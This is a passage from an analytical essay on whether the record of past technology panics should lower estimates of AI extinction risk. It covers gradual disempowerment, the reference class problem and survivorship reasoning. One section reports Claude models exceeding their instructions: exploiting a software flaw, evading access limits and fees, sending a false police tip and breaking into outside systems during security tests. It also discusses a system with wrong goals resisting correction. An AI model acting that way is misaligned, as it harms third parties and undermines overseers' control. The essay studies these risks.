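The other version is the fear of losing control to systems with the wrong goals. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction, because staying switched on, keeping the same goal and acquiring more resources would help it achieve almost any goal. If it can also improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, people will probably be unable to correct it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, rejects this argument. She told El País in 2024 that she did not think a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, and called the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative.

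### Evidence from tests and incidents

There is now some evidence of AI systems doing things nobody told them to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Fortune identified one incident from July, in which a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

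Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

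Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). That explanation would not fit a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

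METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the danger several times. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change highlighted in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it,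 but removed nothing.

These incidents count against the belief that developers can reliably keep their systems within limits and will quickly notice when they fail to. Both abilities would matter far more with a more capable system. But the incidents are not evidence that AI will kill everyone. A false tip to the police is far less serious than extinction, and a model that oversteps its instructions to finish a task may not have any larger plan.

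The low ratings are good evidence about the models of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about later models. The models' limited abilities protect people only until those abilities increase, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. AI could also speed up the research that produces those abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

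### Losing control without a takeover

So far it has been fairly easy to say which fears are about social harm and which are about extinction. Gradual disempowerment, the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, doesn't fit on either side. People lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or even planning to. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
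2. They do this partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of this influence, and what these systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
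5. Each failure makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. People end up unable to command resources or change what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and the customer has money mainly because somebody pays the customer to work. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and by one measure about 60 per cent of national income had gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of that income, and businesses would have less reason to make what those workers want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would likewise have less need to keep its citizens content.

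Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, replied to fears of an AI takeover in 2016 by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (He has since become more worried, mostly about misuse.) Noticing might not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment. A firm that insists on human managers could see the problem and still lose its customers to a rival that has replaced them. Countries could face the same pressure.

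Whether the scenario is an extinction-scale claim depends partly on how it ends. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or government payments, and may live better than they do now, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Humanity would survive, so this version is not an extinction-scale claim, but people could still lose control. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

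They count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it, because humanity would lose its potential forever. Swoboda and colleagues would keep the term mainly for extinction. The disagreement is partly about words. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others when defining their field, and that advice makes sense here too. Calling the scenario "existential" because of its last step would hide how much it has in common with ordinary fears about work and politics.

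Judging the steps separately is more useful. In the early steps of gradual disempowerment, people fail to adjust to AI, so the cases in which people adjusted to earlier technologies are some evidence against those steps. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could adjust because the economy and the state still needed them, and that if AI removes that need, the earlier successes are a poor guide. This reply is plausible but untested, because no society has ever stopped needing most of its people.

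Suppose a reader gives each of steps 3 to 6 a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the steps before it have happened. The chance of reaching the end is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

or about 24 per cent. If the history of successful adjustment persuades the reader to halve the chance of step 3, the result also halves, to about 12 per cent. A failed alarm about weaving machines can therefore lower the estimated risk of extinction by this route, even though nobody thought that looms would kill everyone. It has much less bearing on a sudden takeover, which doesn't depend on how the labour market adjusts.

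The scenario also assumes that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence, as the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. Mass unemployment might instead lead voters to restrict AI while they still could. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control slightly differently, as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. A warning of that kind could be right even if it looked like another exaggerated social fear for years.

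### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object less to the extinction claim itself than to the attention it gets. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. This complaint is about how the warnings affect public debate, so it could be correct even if the danger is real.

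Hoes and Gilardi tested part of it in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

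The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the complaint. But the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and there was no drop in the larger third experiment.

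This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But reading five headlines once is not much like years of news coverage, and people filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, while legislators and funders have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

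On policy, Swoboda and colleagues find the complaint largely unsupported. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. Although one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, they concede that work on present problems and work on extinction risk compete for some effort. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Their evidence is mostly from 2024 or earlier, before the incidents that led some in the industry to call for a slowdown.

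## How much the record of social panics says about an extinction claim

Human extinction from AI would be far worse than the harm people feared from comics. That difference makes past social panics a worse guide to the AI fear only if alarms about extinction prove right more or less often than alarms about morals and nerves.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and those classes can have different base rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. The warning about AI is an alarm about a new technology, a forecast of the end of humanity and a prediction by experts about their own field. Many of the people who give it earn their living from AI. Nothing in the warning settles which of these classes to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises for every serious account of probability,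 including those that don't define it by counting past cases.

In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic advice to use the narrowest class for which reliable figures exist. Thorn illustrates this with fleas in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*. Someone who knows that 5 per cent of dogs have fleas can apply that figure to a neighbour's dachshund. They should drop it if they learn that dachshunds have fleas at a different rate, but not merely because the dog is a dachshund. Similarly, objectors have to claim that warnings about extinction prove right at a different rate from warnings about delinquency, not just that extinction is a different harm.

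Henry Kyburg, who worked on the same problem, proposed a rule for cases where people know little about the narrower class. Suppose 25 per cent of Californians have a university degree, and all anyone knows about southern Californians is that between 10 and 40 per cent of them do. Kyburg's rule lets people still use 25 per cent for a southern Californian, because it falls within that range. This seems to help the panic argument, since nobody has a good figure for how often extinction warnings prove right. The figure for alarms in general would therefore stand until objectors found a better one.

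Thorn thinks Kyburg's rule lets some bad inferences through, but a simpler reply is that nobody has a figure for alarms in general. The usual lists are full of alarms about comics, bicycles and lifts, so at best they give a figure for alarms about social harm, which don't include the extinction warning. Using that figure for the extinction warning is like using a survey of northern Californians to guess whether somebody in San Diego has a degree. The survey might be quite informative, since both places are in the same state, but that depends on how alike the two regions are.

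Some classes overlap without either containing the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of alarms about new technologies proved right, as did 40 per cent of warnings from people who had built the thing they were warning about. The warning about AI belongs to both classes. Thorn considers it reasonable in such cases to say only that the probability lies between the two rates, which would rule out very little here.

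### A weight for past alarms

The record of social panics is irrelevant to the extinction claim only if learning about it would not change a reasonable estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. That condition is hard to meet, because it requires the accuracy of social alarms to give no information about the accuracy of extinction alarms, even though people raise both kinds and newspapers spread both. It is more useful to ask how much information the record gives.

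Medical statisticians face a similar question when they want to add the results of an old drug trial to a new one. The old patients may have differed from the new ones, so statisticians sometimes count each old patient as a fraction of a new patient. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, describe the fraction as a compromise between trusting the old data completely, at 1, and ignoring them completely, at 0. Applied to alarms, the fraction is a transfer weight. It gives the formula

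estimate = (a + wk) / (a + b + wn)

where n is the number of past alarms, k is the number that proved right and w is the transfer weight. The values a and b describe a person's opinion before looking at the record. Their opinion then was a/(a + b), and the sum a + b is the number of past cases that this opinion is worth to them. When a and b are both 0.5, this is the rule for predicting one of two outcomes in Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*.

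Suppose there were 20 past alarms about social harm and two of them proved right. These figures are invented, and a real count would have to decide what to do with alarms that were partly right. With a and b at 0.5, the estimates are:

- at w = 1, (0.5 + 2) / (1 + 20) ≈ 0.12
- at w = 0.25, (0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 5) ≈ 0.17
- at w = 0, 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

The 50 per cent in the last line comes entirely from the values of a and b, before the record is considered, so it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Showing that the record is irrelevant would remove one reason not to worry about AI, but it would not show that there is reason to worry.

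The starting opinion also matters in a way that defenders of the panic argument may not like. The table adds a reader who initially puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, and whose opinion also carries the same weight as one past case.

| Transfer weight | Estimate, starting from 50% | Estimate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9.6% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 8.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |

The record of past panics makes the second reader much more worried, because a tenth of the alarms proved right, which is more than the reader's initial 1 per cent. Hardly anyone would accept this, since the public being right about New York's overhead wires is a poor reason to think AI nine times more likely to kill everyone. But a sceptic who gives full weight to the failed alarms has to do the same for the successful ones, and anyone who finds the result absurd already believes that social panics and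 extinction claims do not share a single success rate.

### Where the weight could come from

Giving all 20 alarms the same weight is a simplification, since nuclear power is more like AI than comics are. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, discuss a patient who wants to know her chances in an operation. The surgeon's earlier patients differed from her in age, weight and blood pressure, so none matches her exactly, and counting them all equally would include many whose results have little bearing on her case. They suggest weighting each earlier patient by similarity to her, then dividing the total weight of the patients whose operations succeeded by the total weight of all the patients. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, had given a mathematical argument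 for such a formula. Roughly, it applies to anyone whose estimate from two sets of cases combined always falls between the estimates they would make from each set alone.

The similarity formula alone can't express the objection that the whole record should count for little. Giving all 20 alarms a weight of 0.25 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 0.25, so the answer stays at 10 per cent. Similarity only determines how much the alarms count relative to each other, such as comics compared with nuclear power. To make the whole record count for less, the formula needs other terms to weigh against it, which are a and b in the transfer formula.

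Unequal weights can make a large difference once a and b are included. Suppose 15 of the 20 alarms were about media and had a weight of 0.05 each, and five were about things that could kill people and had a weight of 0.5 each. If the two successful alarms were both in the second group, the estimate would be

(0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / (1 + 15 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.5) = 1.5 / 4.25 ≈ 0.35

The same 20 alarms, with the same two successes, give an estimate of 12 per cent at full weight and 35 per cent at the lower weight. Two sides arguing about the panic record can therefore be disagreeing about how much weight to give it, without either having mentioned weights.

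Ideally the weights would come from data. Gilboa and colleagues propose choosing the measure of similarity that best explains how past cases turned out. This could work for surgery, because surgeons have seen many patients of every kind and know what happened to them. Nobody has a comparable record of extinction warnings with known outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues concede that their method doesn't suit every question. They say they know of no satisfactory way to give an objective probability of another war in the Middle East, partly because past wars affect later ones. Past alarms also affect later ones. Campaigners against video games could borrow arguments from earlier campaigns against comics, so 20 alarms may provide much less information than 20 independent cases would.

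Even a perfect match between old and new results may do little to settle how much weight the old ones should get. Pawel and colleagues looked at two trials of the same drug, with results of 70.9 and 71.5 per cent. They used a common method that estimates the weight from the data, starting from the assumption that any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Although the results were almost identical, the weight remained nearly as uncertain as before. As an intuitive explanation, they suggest that two trials give only one comparison, however many patients each contains, and one comparison can't show how much trials of this kind usually vary. Social alarms and extinction alarms are also just two groups, so someone could collect thousands of old newspaper articles about bicycles without learning from them how far bicycles resemble AI.

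### Why a longer list hardly helps

Websites that collect old alarms give the impression that each new example strengthens the case. Reznik derives a formula for the best weight that shows when this is false. It depends on how far apart the two success rates are. If past alarms prove right at a rate p and alarms of the new kind at a rate q, the gap between them is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

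where ln is the natural logarithm. D is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The best weight for n past cases is then

w = 1 / (2nD + 1)

If the rates are equal, w is 1 and every past case counts in full. If they differ at all, w shrinks as the list gets longer, and the whole list never counts for more than 1/(2D) cases.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 per cent of social alarms prove right and 30 per cent of extinction warnings would. D is then about 0.116, and the social alarms can never count for more than about 4.3 cases, however many there are. Twenty of them should have a weight of about 0.18 each, while a thousand should have about 0.004 each and would count for hardly more in total. If extinction warnings were instead less reliable than social alarms, with only 2 per cent proving right, the limit would be about six cases.

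So a fixed weight of 0.25 is less cautious than it looks. It does little harm with 20 alarms, but it counts a thousand alarms as 250 cases and lowers the estimate from 50 per cent to about 10, as if there were no difference between comics and AI. Anyone who discounts old alarms because they differ from the alarm about AI has to discount each one more heavily as the number of alarms grows.

Reznik worked out the rule for predicting a long run of new cases, but humanity will face the question about AI only once, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. The rule also can't produce the right weight for AI, because it requires the success rate of extinction warnings, which is the unknown we are trying to estimate. It shows that after the first couple of dozen failed alarms about media and manners, finding another hundred would add almost nothing unless such alarms and extinction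 warnings had very similar success rates.

### Causes that alarms share

The best reason to give past panics substantial weight is that they may have the same causes as the fear of AI. If newspapers and their readers produce waves of fear regardless of the facts, then the mistaken fear of radio is evidence about the process that also produces the fear of AI, even though a radio is nothing like a superintelligent machine.

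In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue in detail that this process was at work in 2023. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. Their account begins with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's language models was sentient. The first stories about ChatGPT were about cheating students. Then in February 2023 a *New York Times* columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, which became one of the newspaper's most-read stories. Open letters about existential risk followed in the spring, and by June *Time* had "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. They borrow an explanation from Grady and Castro, who wrote that once the media notice a panic, outlets compete to make the most outlandish claim.

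This explains the headlines persuasively, but it is less convincing about where the arguments came from. More than sixty years before ChatGPT, Norbert Wiener was already worrying about machines that people could not control. Competition between newspapers can explain why millions of people heard the argument in 2023, but not why mathematicians found it plausible in 1960. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, who oppose strict rules for AI, also grant that calling the reaction a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless.

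Grady and Castro describe a last stage of the panic cycle in which people mock the old fears and the alarmists turn to something newer. Their example, in an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project, is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 *Wired* article in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robots, genetic engineering and tiny self-copying machines could make humans an endangered species. Eight years later the magazine ran a calmer article called "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer". But Joy had written about the technologies of the twenty-first century, and an article in 2008 could not show how they would turn out. People often stop paying attention to a fear before anyone knows whether it was justified, so the cycle is better evidence of how public attention shifts than of how dangerous a technology is.

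Ben Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, puts more emphasis on the audience. He argues that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply because, since the world wars, most people in the West have believed that it is human nature to destroy ourselves with our own inventions. Campaigners, journalists and novelists fill in the details. He notes that some frightening scenarios never caught on, including engineered pandemics, weapons that burn out electronics, and self-copying machines, partly because they fit this belief less well and partly because the most capable campaigners chose other causes. If he is right, the popularity of the fear of AI is very weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but the obscurity of a fear would be equally weak evidence of safety. Many scientists now take engineered pandemics seriously, for example. Tyler Austin Harper argues that extinction panics follow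 rapid changes in science and politics, which likewise explains when people become afraid but not whether they have reason to.

Landau-Taylor also argues that educated people are taken in because experts put guesses into elaborate models, and readers mistake the amount of calculation for evidence. One of his examples is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI would arrive, which followed what Cotra admitted was a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. This criticism is fair to some forecasts of dates. It has less force against the argument about wrong goals, which isn't a forecast of a date and doesn't depend on a chart.

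Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), finds a much older shared cause. Thelot divides religious prophecies of the apocalypse into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue and a utopia. Predictions about AI follow the same six stages, with researchers who solve the problem of AI's goals as the saviour. Wikipedia lists more than 200 dated predictions of the apocalypse. Thelot concludes that the AI predictions matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

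The comparison fits the hopes for AI better than the fears, because people who think AI will kill everyone mostly expect the story to stop at the fourth stage. Landau-Taylor leaves religious prophecies out of his history for a similar reason, since believers expected a permanent utopia brought about by Christ, not a machine. Real events can also have a familiar plot. A war often has a corrupt old order, ignored warnings, great suffering and a hopeful reconstruction, but that doesn't mean the people who predicted it were expressing an ancient anxiety.

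### How far a shared cause can lower the estimate

A complaint is weaker evidence of danger if the cause of earlier false alarms could also have produced it. Suppose a patient who has seen the doctor about 20 harmless rashes now complains of chest pain. Suppose also that 5 per cent of patients of that age have heart trouble, and 95 per cent of those who have it complain of chest pain. If only 10 per cent of the others complain, a complaint raises the chance of heart trouble from 5 per cent to 33 per cent. But if this patient is a worrier, and 80 per cent of worriers with healthy hearts complain, the complaint raises the chance from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent.

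The rashes lower the figure a lot, but they can't bring it below 5 per cent, which is what the doctor would have estimated if the patient had said nothing. This assumes that worriers complain at least as often when they are ill as when they are well. If the doctor records the patient's heartbeat and finds something wrong, the recording is as strong evidence as it would be for anyone else.

For AI, the panic record can cancel only the evidence that comes from people being alarmed. Someone who fears extinction mainly because Geoffrey Hinton fears it, or because *Time* put it on the cover, has good reason to lower their estimate of the risk after learning how often people are frightened for nothing. Someone who relies on the argument about goals, or on tests in which models went beyond their instructions, has much less reason to. Few people rely on only one of these kinds of reason. The general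 mood may also affect whether a person finds an argument convincing, and if it does, the record gives them a reason to check the argument again.

Unlike the doctor's reasoning, the transfer formula pulls every starting estimate towards the success rate of past alarms, because it treats the new alarm as another case of a similar kind. Doctors also know about hearts from sources other than counting complaints. Likewise, the more someone knows about AI itself, the larger a and b should be. If a and b were 10 each, the same 20 alarms at a weight of 0.25 would lower an estimate of 50 per cent only to 42 per cent.

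### A mechanism to check

Some past fears of technology came with a stated mechanism. Doctors who thought railway travel caused madness said that jolting damaged the brain and spine, and Fredric Wertham had a mechanism for the harm he attributed to comics. The common objection that the fear of AI has a stated mechanism, while the old fears were vague, misdescribes this history. If many false alarms had a mechanism too, having one can't be what separates true alarms from false ones.

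An alarm is easier to check when it specifies a mechanism. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate whether burning air would lose more energy than it gained. Surgeons could have examined the spines of passengers who had not been in accidents. Some parts of the argument about AI can also be checked. Researchers can test whether a model resists correction or behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, and the results should change people's minds far more than anything about the panic over comics. Other parts, such as whether a much more capable system would seek power over humans, are harder to test before such a system exists. For those, people still have to rely partly on expert judgement, so the record of what people get wrong about new technology is somewhat more relevant.

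But people also ignore real dangers. Smokers and tobacco companies dismissed the early evidence about lung cancer, and oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors had warned that it was poisonous. Hansen and Tickner found that few of the supposed false alarms they checked were false. Adjusting the estimate for flaws in human judgement means considering both a bias towards panic, which would be a reason to lower it, and a bias towards complacency, which would be a reason to raise it.

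Forecasters also have incentives towards complacency. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where in March 2026 the average user gave a 5 per cent chance that nearly everyone would be dead by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points. They warn that these figures are probably too low, because users compete for points and could not collect any for correctly predicting human extinction. But gloomy forecasts can bring forecasters a reputation for foresight or a grant for research on AI risk now. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

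### Are larger harms less likely?

Some people think the difference between social harm and extinction strengthens the panic argument. They reason that if people were usually wrong when they predicted harms as modest as bad nerves, they are even more likely to be wrong when they predict human extinction.

Extinction would be a serious harm, so the chance that AI kills everyone can't be greater than the chance that it does serious harm of some kind. Anyone who puts the chance of serious harm at 20 per cent must put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent or lower. This limit applies only to harms that extinction would necessarily include. The chance that AI makes students lazy doesn't limit the chance of extinction, because AI could kill everyone without making students lazy.

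The rule doesn't carry over from one technology to another. Lifts were very unlikely to cause brain fever, but that doesn't limit how dangerous hydrogen bombs are. A reader could reasonably think that a large nuclear war is more likely to kill most of humanity than sewing machines were to corrupt the women who used them. The lesser harms in the panic record were feared from earlier technologies, while the extinction claim is about AI.

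A weaker version of the argument holds. Whatever the technology, more things usually have to go wrong for a disaster to kill everyone than for it to kill a few people, and small disasters are far more common than large ones. This is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but it comes from what people know about disasters and would be just as good if there had been no past panics. In the formula, it belongs in a and b. Someone who starts with a low estimate because extinction is rare, and then gives the failed alarms extra weight for the same reason, is counting that fact twice.

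Objectors may be right that extinction claims are too different from social ones to share a success rate, but the extinction claims may be the less reliable of the two.

### The argument from coffee

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument. People had answered warnings about AI by pointing out that rulers once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. Alexander could not see how this was better than arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. But intelligent people kept using the argument, so he tried to work out what they might mean by it.

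Alexander first considered that the coffee example might be meant to encourage humility, by showing that confident people can be wrong about danger. But this only answers people who claim to be certain that AI will kill everyone, and hardly anyone does. He then considered that the example might be meant to remind listeners of the many other false alarms they know about. He answered that they also know about many dangers that people ignored until it was too late, such as tobacco and global warming. Anyone who uses one list has to show that it is longer than the other, and he thought nobody had done so.

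Alexander also considered that the coffee example might be a small piece of evidence among many. Its value would then depend on how the speaker found it. He compared it to hearing that Russia has good tanks from somebody who wants to argue that Russia will win its war in Ukraine. Someone looking for Russian advantages will find one whether or not Russia is going to win, and someone looking for false alarms will find coffee whether 90 per cent of alarms are false or only 10 per cent. If coffee had come up in a random sample of alarms, it would count for slightly more, but Alexander thought that people have so much other evidence about what is dangerous that one random case would hardly matter.

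Alexander admitted that his own side also argues from single examples chosen because they fit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for instance, likes to tell how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows only that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Alexander had enjoyed it without noticing that it was the same kind of argument.

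People often bring up the panic over coffee in reply to the claim that there must be something in fears about AI because thousands of people, including important ones, are frightened. That is a reasonable reply, because the coffee example shows that important people can be frightened without much cause, so their fear is weaker evidence of danger. But the example doesn't rebut an explanation of why a capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction, because it doesn't bear on any step of that explanation.

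A defender can also improve the argument by counting how often past alarms were exaggerated. Alexander, in demanding two lists, is asking for this base rate. For a limited class, such as fears that a new medium will ruin children, a fair sample might well show that most alarms were exaggerated. That would be a respectable finding, but the defender would still have to show how much a finding about children's media bears on claims about extinction.

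### The outside view

People sometimes reply to all of this that there is nothing to weigh, because no past case is close enough to be of any use. Growiec and Prettner write that for the chance of an AI catastrophe there are "no historical precedents or even close analogies". They break the question into parts. One part is whether AI that can do all valuable work better than humans arrives. The others are whether it takes over the important decisions, whether it has the wrong goals when it does, and, if its goals were right at first, whether they go wrong later without anyone being able to correct them. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of these, then the chance of catastrophe, which in their usage includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction, is

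p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who knows nothing about any of the four could put each at 50 per cent, which gives about 19 per cent for the catastrophe as a whole. An equally ignorant person could start with the whole catastrophe and put that at 50 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than two because they divided the question differently. Anyone who throws out every past case therefore depends on starting values that are hard to defend, and it is no surprise that the experts Growiec and Prettner list give estimates from zero to almost 100 per cent.

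The dispute over whether to use past cases is older than the present fear of AI. Psychologists distinguish between the inside view, which means predicting an outcome from the details of the case, and the outside view, which means predicting it from how similar cases turned out. The outside view is often more accurate. For example, people who plan a building project in detail tend to expect it to finish on time, and would make a better estimate by looking up how late such projects usually are.

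Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger from AI, rejected using the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, to predict when AI would arrive. In the mailing list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that the method needs cases that are nearly independent and nearly alike, as repeated throws of a die are, and that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He regarded comparisons with history as mere analogies, which people tended to choose after deciding what the answer should be. The argument applies equally to whether AI is dangerous.

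The economist Robin Hanson replied within hours in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), arguing that comparisons can be useful even when the cases are less alike than Yudkowsky required. He grouped Yudkowsky's prediction with all other predictions of events said to be so different from existing ones that nothing else was similar. If most such predictions failed, then claiming that an event is beyond comparison is itself a reason to doubt the prediction.

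Yudkowsky later objected, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, that people use the phrase to end arguments and penalize anyone who continues. He thought ending an argument that way was appropriate only where the evidence had settled the matter, for example through repeated experiments with clear results. He accepted that the outside view is excellent for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, because there are a dozen earlier years that differ from this one no more than they differ from each other. For the distant future, he thought, each side can pick the reference class that gives the answer it wants, so the two sides end up trading reference classes.

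The old technology panics do badly by the Christmas-shopping standard because they aren't similar to one another. A nuclear reactor has about as little in common with a comic book as AI does. This makes it harder to say that AI alone falls outside the class, but it also makes it doubtful that anyone could have used the class to predict much about any of its members. Someone who had studied the fears of novels and coffee houses, for example, would have learned little about Chernobyl.

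Defenders of the outside view can point to the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which good forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. Those forecasters also had many possible reference classes for every question, but having to choose among them did not make the method arbitrary. Even a quite unreliable outside view can be better than the detailed reasoning most people would use instead. However, the tournaments mostly asked about events a few months or a year ahead, so they don't show that a base rate taken from Victorian railways works for the next fifty years of AI. In ordinary debate, people also now call almost anything an outside view, including a general suspicion of strange ideas, so habits that Tetlock never tested get credit for the success of careful forecasters.

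A warning about AI fits more clearly into Hanson's class than into the list of social panics when the person giving it says that nothing like this has ever happened before. But the class includes some predictions that came true. The physicists who told governments in 1939 that a single bomb might destroy a whole port were describing a weapon unlike any that existed, and they were right within six years. To get a base rate, somebody would have to collect such predictions without knowing in advance how they turned out. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had done that in 2005, so Hanson's reply showed that an outside view of AI was possible but did not establish what that view was.

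## Counting alarms when no one could survive to record a true one

Anyone who thinks panics over comics and bicycles are a poor guide to human extinction can count only the warnings of extinction. People have given such warnings for about a century, and humanity has survived. Some sceptics argue that the base rate of human extinction is therefore zero, and that forecasters should start every estimate of the danger from AI at zero.

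No past warning of human extinction has come true, but anyone able to count would find the same, however great the danger had been, because extinction would have left no one to record that a warning was right. Inferring safety from that count is like an eighty-year-old woman concluding that she will never die because she has survived every illness so far.

### Ten dangerous inventions

Imagine a thousand inhabited planets that each invent the same ten technologies, and let each technology have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance that a planet survives all ten is

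0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent, so roughly 107 of the planets survive. Historians on every one of them find ten warnings of extinction and ten false alarms. They might well conclude that such warnings are always wrong, yet an eleventh technology of the same kind would again have a 20 per cent chance of killing them. A forecaster who had put the danger at exactly 20 per cent each time would have been right about the odds and would still look like a crank.

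This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect the evidence. Survival may still be some evidence of safety. If each technology had only a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 904 of the thousand planets would survive. Their historians would also find ten false alarms, but there would be more than eight times as many surviving planets as under the higher risk. People who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely might then put the chance that they live with the higher one at about one in ten.

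Whether they are entitled to reason this way is a matter of dispute.

### The case for an anthropic shadow

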